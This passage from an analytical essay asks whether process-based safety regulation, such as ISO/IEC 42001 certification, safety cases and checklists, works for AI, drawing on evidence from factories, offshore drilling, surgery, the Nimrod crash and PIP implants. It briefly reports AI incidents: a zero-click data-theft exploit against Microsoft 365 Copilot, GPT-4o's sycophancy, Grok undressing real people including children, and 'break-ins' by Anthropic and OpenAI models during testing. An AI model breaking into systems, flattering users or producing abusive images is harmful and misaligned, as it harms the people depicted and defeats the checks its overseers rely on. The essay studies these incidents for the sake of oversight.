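All these workplaces chose to be certified, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when a law makes everyone take part. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* describes Robert Kagan's study of pulp and paper mills in four countries. Kagan classed managers along a range from "true believers", who looked for improvements beyond what the law required, to "environmental laggards", who resisted their basic legal duties. A voluntary standard will mostly attract managers closer to the true believers, while a compulsory one also reaches the laggards, who have more to improve but are more likely to do the minimum.

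In 2005 the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme made outside certification compulsory for its members. But compared with similar plants outside the programme, members' plants had no statistically significant fall in accidents.

The results were more encouraging for state laws on toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to review their production and write plans for reducing toxic pollution, without telling them what to change or by how much. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 factories nationwide and found that those under these laws cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other factories did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a toxic ingredient, instead of treating the waste afterwards.

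The factories here had to take part, which removes much of the selection problem, but some remains because states chose whether to pass the laws. A state whose voters care about pollution may also inspect factories more often or embarrass polluters in the press, and either could lower releases even if the plans had no effect.

Factories also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. Total weight is a crude measure of harm, because one chemical may be far more dangerous per kilogram than another.

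Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear's study as part of their evidence for regulating AI in a similar way. In earlier work, Coglianese and Nash considered four empirical studies of such strategies and drew a more guarded conclusion. They recommended wider use but thought the benefits were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for these strategies to become the main means of environmental protection.

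### Disasters that are too rare to count

Injuries and toxic releases happen often enough that counting them can show whether a safety rule works. Explosions on oil rigs are too rare for this, although preventing them is a main reason for requiring safety management there. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report from the US National Academies' Transportation Research Board, examined this problem in the pipeline and offshore oil industries.

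In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Weeks earlier, President Obama had said that technology had made offshore drilling significantly safer, and the accident statistics had given little reason to doubt it. After the explosion, the government required every offshore operator to have a safety management system, but the board's committee found it hard to tell whether this had reduced the risk.

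Suppose a certain kind of disaster happens on average once every 20 years, and a new rule halves that rate. The chance of a decade without a disaster rises from 61% to 78%. Because such a decade is likely with or without the rule, it is very weak evidence that the rule works. We would need 60 years without a disaster to reject the old rate at the usual 95% level. Likewise, a disaster in the first year after the rule wouldn't prove that it had failed.

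Rules about management are even harder to evaluate than other rules. Most firms already had some kind of management system, so only improvements to it count as a benefit. Many offshore drilling companies work in several countries. Britain had required such systems for years, so a company based there might have changed very little to satisfy the American rule. The committee suggested tracking near misses to help monitor the rule's effects, but warned that near misses may not be closely enough related to major accidents to serve as legal limits.

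The Transportation Research Board also described how the benefits can wear off. Managers deal with the easy problems first, and for some firms the yearly plan then becomes paperwork. People in the offshore industry call this "pencil-whipping", writing extensive documents that have little to do with how anyone works. Some small firms that handled hazardous chemicals moved them off-site to stay below the amount that triggered the rule, and some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe storage.

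Inspectors can counter this, but it takes many skilled people. British and Norwegian regulators examine an operator's safety plan before work begins, then visit offshore sites for long periods to see whether crews follow it. American pipeline inspectors mostly review plans and records that are already in use, which requires fewer experts but doesn't directly confirm that anyone carried out the plan. *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of the National Academies' report, concludes that claims about the merits of different types of regulation are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking.

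### The same checklist in eight hospitals and in 101

Surgery has better data, because operations happen every day and hospitals record deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's identity and the surgical site, check whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour, and count the sponges and needles so that none is left inside the patient.

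In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues compared patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals, each in a different country, introduced a surgical safety checklist. Deaths fell by almost half.

From 2010, Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and they reported using it in almost all operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after.

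| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. This rules out the large benefit that Haynes and colleagues found, but not a smaller one. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth the few minutes a checklist takes.

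Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that Ontario's teams had mostly not used the checklist, despite what their hospitals reported. A nurse can tick "antibiotics given" when the surgeon is already cutting, but the checklist helps the patient only if the team notices that the drug hasn't been given and gives it.

Haynes and colleagues had measured some of these actions directly. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. The share who received all six tracked safety steps rose from 34% to 57%, so even in the successful study, teams missed at least one step for 43% of patients.

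Ontario's results are consistent with Leape's explanation but can't confirm it, because nobody recorded what happened in the operating rooms. If the checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as it seemed to in the eight hospitals, but Ontario's teams performed it properly in only a fifth of operations, deaths would fall by about 9%, which is close to what Urbach and colleagues observed. The same drop would occur if every team performed the checklist properly but it was much less effective in Ontario.

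There are good reasons to expect a smaller benefit from the checklist in Ontario. Before the checklist was introduced, Ontario's patients were less than half as likely to die as patients in the eight hospitals, and its hospitals may already have followed most of the steps on the checklist. The eight hospitals also had local leaders who introduced the checklist and trained the staff, while Ontario did not make team training compulsory. Three months may also have been too short for habits to change.

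Haynes and colleagues may also have overestimated the benefit. Their study had no comparison hospitals, so they would have credited the checklist with any other improvements during the year. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) addressed this in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, a trial in which surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations, though the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. This makes it hard to argue that checklists don't work in rich countries. More likely, they work when a team adopts them properly, and a government can more easily require teams to fill in the form than to work together.

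### A safety case that missed a fire risk

In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air pipe. The danger had been in the design for decades, and engineers had made it worse when they fitted the aircraft for refuelling in flight.

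The Nimrod had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished only about a year and a half before the crash. It was meant to find dangers like the one that caused the crash. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's project team accepted the work anyway, and QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, failed to stop it.

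Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that everyone already believed the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for some 30 years. The safety case became a way to document that belief. Several organisations had signed it, which made it look well checked, but each relied too much on the others.

The case also gives defenders of process some support. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risk, and the crew would not have died. He can't prove this, but it is plausible, since any aircraft engineer knows not to put fuel next to a hot pipe. Finding the hazard required someone to look carefully in the right part of the aircraft. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and more focused on the main risks.

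### An audited factory with the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to more than 300,000 women worldwide. EU law required an outside body to audit the company's quality system, and the German firm TÜV Rheinland did so for years. In its file, PIP described an approved medical silicone, but it filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel of its own that no regulator had approved.

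PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its staff hid the evidence beforehand. The auditors therefore confirmed that the company had suitable procedures for making one product, but it was mostly making a different one. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports of ruptured implants. A British expert group later concluded that PIP implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as others, though it found no evidence that the gel caused serious long-term illness. A French court sent the company's founder to prison for fraud.

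PIP was willing to falsify its paperwork, so better paperwork would not have helped. Catching the fraud required cutting open an implant bought from a hospital, or comparing how much approved silicone the company bought with how many implants it sold. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an auditor had no general duty to test devices, make surprise visits or examine business records unless it had signs that something was wrong. A new EU medical device law adopted that year requires auditors of such products to visit without warning at least once every five years and to test samples.

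An AI auditor could make a similar check by questioning the public version of a chatbot without telling the company and comparing its answers with those in the test report. If the pharmacy chatbot's maker had tested a carefully filtered version but sold a cheaper one, this check would have a good chance of exposing the switch.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

The surgical results apply best to checks whose value is already clear, such as confirming that a test environment is offline or having a second person approve a new system prompt. Each is a short, specific action that prevents a known failure, like giving antibiotics before an operation. The Ontario results suggest that developers' reports of doing such checks are poor evidence that they did them.

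None of these studies measured whether a process helps people find dangers that nobody has thought of, which developers of frontier AI often have to do. Surgeons, for example, knew that infections kill patients long before anyone wrote the checklist. The Nimrod is the closest case, but its danger was an ordinary one that careful engineers could have recognised.

The products in these studies also changed slowly. A factory that improves its safety this year will probably use much the same machines next year, so the improvement lasts and researchers have time to observe it. The Danish researchers followed workplaces for three years after certification. A three-year study of an AI company would follow a product that may change several times a year, as GPT-4o did.

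There are also far too few frontier developers and recorded incidents for a study like these. If incidents occur independently and researchers compare equally long periods before and after a new rule, they would need about 350 serious incidents in the first period to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. They would still need about 47 to detect a 50% fall, and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models described earlier total only five.

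Incident counts are unreliable because a better process may find incidents that a worse one would miss. This is less of a problem for patient deaths in hospitals, which are harder to overlook. Anthropic's record looked worse after it searched its transcripts, though the search had not made its models more dangerous.

Selection bias will complicate any early study of ISO/IEC 42001. The first AI companies to seek certification may well be more careful than the rest, as were the American workplaces that sought OHSAS 18001 certification. Comparing them with uncertified companies would then overstate the certificate's effect. The certificate might still help customers choose a careful supplier, but it will be less useful for this if large buyers or governments start to require it and careless companies get it too.

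Researchers studying AI don't have to wait for accidents, because they can put thousands of questions to a chatbot before and after its maker adopts a risk-management process. A regulator could phase in a requirement in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did with their checklist, across a few hundred firms that sell customer-service chatbots, and have outsiders measure the rate of harmful answers. The trial could show whether the requirement reduces failures that testers already know how to recognise. It would be much harder to run for frontier models, because only a handful of companies make them.

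## Can hazards be found without a formal process, and can process hide them?

Users, researchers and journalists have found serious hazards in AI products without seeing the developer's records, so the developer's process can't be necessary for finding them. Correcting them is different, because usually only the developer can do it. A formal process can also make hazards harder to find, by using up testers' time or convincing people that someone has already looked.

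### Three hazards that outsiders found

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a flaw that could have let an attacker steal this data without the victim clicking on anything, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). They reported it to Microsoft and published their findings in June, after Microsoft fixed it. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that the flaw had not affected its customers.

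Ordinary customers found another fault a year later. Companies can label an email confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from using it. Copilot Chat was using confidential emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite this policy. Both Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) and Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* date the first customer reports to 21 January 2026. Microsoft later said that nobody had seen information they weren't already allowed to see, because Copilot had only drawn on users' own emails. But the companies had set a policy to keep Copilot from using those emails. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages end up in Sent Items, so checking that folder looks like an easy test.

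In late December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them or show them in bikinis. Dawn's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X* (2026) reports that some of those people were children, and that Reuters and other outlets documented numerous cases. Grok posted many of the images publicly, so outsiders could measure the problem. The research group AI Forensics collected 20,000 of them from the week to 1 January, and its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% show people in minimal clothing and 2% show people who appear to be under 18. Grok's maker, xAI, acknowledged "lapses in safeguards", according to Zeale (2026).

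Users also exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, and staff at Anthropic could see without a formal test that Mythos Preview was skilled at hacking. These cases refute the literal claim that nobody finds hazards without a formal process.

Public cases don't show what share of hazards outsiders find. A hazard that a developer catches before release rarely makes the news, while one that customers find often does, so these cases will make outsiders look more important than they are. Outsiders also see little of what happens inside a laboratory. For example, the break-ins by Anthropic's models were discovered through the company's own transcripts.

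### From a report to a repair

Aim's researchers could demonstrate the flaw in Copilot, but they couldn't change its code. Someone at the developer has to receive such a report, reproduce the problem and fix it.

| Hazard | When outsiders noticed | When the developer repaired it |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft through Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Copilot's use of confidential emails | 21 January 2026, by two accounts | Began on 3 February, still reaching some customers on 19 February |
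| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025 | Partly, by mid-January 2026 |

Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft rated the data-theft flaw critical, yet the repair still took about four months.

Most of the delay in fixing the problem with confidential emails may have come before anyone started work on it. According to a log seen by The Stack, Microsoft identified the faulty code and began sending out a repair within three hours of first logging the problem on 3 February. If customers had been reporting it since 21 January, Microsoft took 13 days to log it. The Stack cautions that 21 January may instead be the date of an update that broke the policy. Either way, engineers found the faulty code quickly once they were looking for it.

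*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle disclosure, found that 96 of the companies it sampled had no channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Even a company with a good security channel may reject a complaint about something like Grok's images, because nobody has broken into anything and the product is doing what users ask.

This matters most for harms spread thinly over many people. Sidhu and colleagues argue that the developer and the company using its model may both be unable to detect these harms, so discovery depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Other warning signs are scattered across cloud providers, partner companies and apps built on the model, and no single company sees them all. The developer can then learn of the problem only through a complaints channel. People already report 38.3% of incidents in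 Microsoft's generative AI services.

Reproducing a fault is easy if it happens every time. The writer at Office365ITPros sent one confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny", asked Copilot about it and confirmed that the repair had worked. But language models often fail only some of the time. Suppose a customer reports that the pharmacy chatbot recommended a harmful dose, and the same question produces that answer in 1% of attempts. An engineer who tries it 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.99²⁰), so she will probably close the report as a mistake. She would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance. After a repair, she would need about as many clean attempts to be confident that the rate had fallen below 1%. She also needs a log of which version the customer used, because testing a different one would waste all this work.

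The case for a formal process is therefore stronger for correcting hazards than for finding them, though even correction doesn't strictly require much formality. Someone with access to the system could repair a fault in an afternoon without writing anything down. But without records, the team would struggle to show that the repair worked or to stop a later update from undoing it, as happened when old instructions returned to Grok in July 2025.

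A developer also has to want to fix the hazard. xAI had little need for a better way to find out about Grok's images, which were on its own platform and in the news. Indicator cites a researcher who counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images from Grok on X in 24 hours. Zeale reports that by 7 January xAI still hadn't announced even a partial suspension of image generation. By 13–14 January, AI Forensics saw a drop that suggested new safeguards on X, but Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images. A list of every product that uses the model would help a developer avoid leaving such a gap by accident, but not if the developer knew about the other products and left them for later.

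Defenders could reply that receiving complaints is part of risk management, since the cycle includes monitoring and communication. That is fair, but if everything that helps people find and fix hazards counts as process, then process is necessary by definition, and the claim that it is necessary no longer gives a developer any reason to adopt a particular standard.

### How process can hide a hazard

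Ziosi and colleagues note that planning determines which impacts a firm emphasises, whom it consults and how it measures success. A plan helps people search for hazards, but it also steers them away from whatever it leaves out. Copilot's fault apparently affected only two folders, and the inbox was not one of them, so a tester who left a confidential email in the inbox and asked Copilot about it would have recorded a pass. A colleague who later worried about confidential emails might find that record and decide to test something else.

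A record can also describe a known problem so blandly that few people notice it. In its first alert about the emails, Microsoft said that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", but customers had reported that a control against data leaks wasn't working. The Stack suggests that the wording helped keep the fault largely unnoticed for two weeks, until the news site BleepingComputer reported it.

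Paperwork can reduce detection simply by taking time. Suppose a formal process multiplies the hazards found per hour of testing by *g*, but takes up a share *x* of the testers' time. Compared with informal testing, the team then finds

*g* × (1 − *x*)

times as many hazards. If the process makes each hour 25% more productive, the team breaks even when paperwork takes 20% of its time. Beyond that, it finds fewer hazards than it would have found informally. If the process doubles productivity, paperwork can take almost half the time before the team is worse off. The formula assumes that finds are proportional to hours. A team that has already found most of what it can find would lose less by spending time on forms.

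Workplace safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for work done in the name of safety that doesn't make operations safer. The Australian Institute of Health & Safety's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes two forms of it on building sites. Some practices rest on assumptions that the evidence doesn't support, and others continue out of habit after the work has changed. One safety coordinator described a "generic and outdated" policy that no longer matched what the company did. The research found that firms add requirements easily, especially after an accident, but have trouble removing them. They also tend to turn the lesson of one accident into a rule for everyone, including people whose work doesn't involve the risk.

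AI developers could easily do the same. The extra tests that OpenAI and Anthropic promised after their faulty updates were sensible, but they will take time at every update, whether or not they still reveal problems. Tests can also become obsolete quickly, as Anthropic's older cybersecurity tests did with Mythos Preview. A developer could limit clutter by giving each test an expiry date and requiring someone to justify renewing it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Microsoft merged review steps for its AI products to reduce duplicated effort.

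The evidence on clutter comes from construction, and it is stronger on whether useless safety work exists than on how many hazards people miss because of it. Frontier AI companies probably have too little process in many areas, given the low grades that Stelling and colleagues gave their safety frameworks. But a company can have too many forms for minor risks while lacking a plan for a major one.

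Tests can also mislead when they become targets. The construction research found no support for using the rate of all recordable injuries as a reliable guide to the risk of serious ones. A site manager under pressure to lower that rate can prevent many cut fingers while a badly maintained crane remains just as dangerous. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it relied on user approval in testing GPT-4o.

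This can happen even if nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests each one 1,000 times. Each version should fail about ten times, but by chance the best of the ten will fail only five or six times on average. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the recorded failure rate will be about 0.55%, little more than half the true rate. The developer can correct this by adding a step to the process and testing the chosen version again on fresh questions before publishing a figure.

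### Certificates held during incidents

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can give false assurance in a similar way, but only an incident within the certificate's scope is a fair test of it. The auditor A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere applies to the company's management system "as defined by the scope". Scopes can be narrow, as with the certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced for four named AI services. A failure in any other AWS product would be weak evidence about that certificate.

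Both Copilot faults fall within the scope of Microsoft's certification, since Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as the certified services. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced the certificate on 25 March 2025. Aim had reported the data-theft flaw about two months earlier, and Microsoft didn't repair it until May. The fault with confidential emails came the following year, while the certificate was in force. An auditor recertified Copilot in March 2026, weeks after that fault was repaired. According to Help Net Security, neither this audit nor the previous one recorded any failures to meet the standard or any suggestions for improvement.

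The auditor may well have been right, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a product without faults. Microsoft received both sets of reports and repaired both problems, which is what a management system is for. But Microsoft tells customers that the certificate confirms its ability "to effectively manage risks". A customer could easily take that as evidence that Copilot keeps confidential emails out of its answers, and for a while Copilot failed to do so. Labels can mislead people in the same way. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance architect, told The Stack that most executives believe they have met their duty of care once they apply a label.

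The more often auditors fail firms that are bad at finding hazards, the more a clean audit should reassure customers. Suppose auditors pass 99% of firms that are good at finding hazards and 95% of firms that are bad at it. A customer who initially thinks a firm is equally likely to be good or bad should raise her estimate that it is good from 50% to only 51% after it passes. If auditors passed just 30% of the bad firms, she should raise her estimate to 77%.

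Anthropic's certificate is harder to interpret because it may not have covered the internal tests in which the models' break-ins happened. Anthropic (2025) announced the certificate on 13 January 2025 and associated it with "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". The break-ins began about a year later, and the company took months to notice them. Anthropic lists the certificate on a support page about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its service for software developers. The public registry entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), doesn't give the certificate's scope.

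The Hugging Face break-in is no better a test of the standard. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated a week after the company disclosed the break-in, lists which products fall under various security and privacy audits. It doesn't mention ISO/IEC 42001 or cover internal tests of unreleased models.

Copilot is therefore the only one of these products for which public documents connect a certificate to an incident. Its case shows that a company can receive a clean audit soon after a serious fault, but one company is too few to establish whether certified products have more or fewer faults than others.

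### What critics would require instead

Some critics doubt that a firm can list its hazards in advance. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that regulation assumes people can foresee and control the risks of their activities. But the user of an AI agent chooses only the goal, while the agent chooses how to pursue it and may bring in other agents. Knowledge is also divided between companies, because a model's developer doesn't know how a bank will use it and the bank doesn't know the model's weaknesses. Reed and colleagues still think regulators can hold the bank responsible, but they want regulation to cover the developer too and to become active instead of reactive.

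A law could instead limit what a model may do, for example by prohibiting chatbots from undressing people in photographs or allowing at most one in 1,000 answers to give a harmful dose. Outsiders can check the public product, as AI Forensics did with Grok, without relying on developer records that might be false. But a developer can't know it will stay within the limit unless it tests each new version before release, which requires documented evaluations and change control. Regulators would also need the developer's logs to enforce a limit on what models do inside a laboratory.

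Requiring a safety case would increase reliance on records. Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers in nuclear and other industries maintain them from the start of a system's development until its retirement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI for starting only after a model is finished, and arguing that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test their engines, but they also rely on design decisions made to prevent accidents. The equivalent for AI might be to change a model's training so that it learns less about weapons, and to include that decision in the argument for its safety. Such an argument would require a record of the training, and every later change to the model could weaken the argument.

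Mathematical guarantees depend less on records, but a proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen. "No email with a confidential label reaches the model" is fairly exact, and conventional software can enforce it. A proof that covered every folder would have ruled out Copilot's fault. "The chatbot never gives a harmful dose" is much harder to state exactly, because harm depends on the patient's weight, illnesses and other medicines. Proofs therefore suit the controls around a model better than they suit its answers. The developer also has to repeat at least part of a proof when the code changes. Mylonas made a similar point about Copilot, telling The Stack that customers' security is only as strong as the provider's latest update.

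Of the ways to find hazards, slowing development requires the fewest records. Suppose users have a 10% chance each month of discovering a particular hazard in a released model. They have a 27% chance of finding it if the developer replaces the model after three months, and a 72% chance if the developer waits a year. Slower releases would therefore help people find more hazards before the next model arrives, without any paperwork. But they would not make the developer fix those hazards, and more people might be harmed while the old model stays in use.

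A government could enforce a minimum gap between releases by watching what companies put on the market. To stop companies from training new models, it would need records of how much computing power they use, but not of the hazards they have found. A pause that lasts until a model is safe enough would depend much more on process, because someone would have to set a safety criterion, test the model against it and confirm that the developer released the version that was tested.
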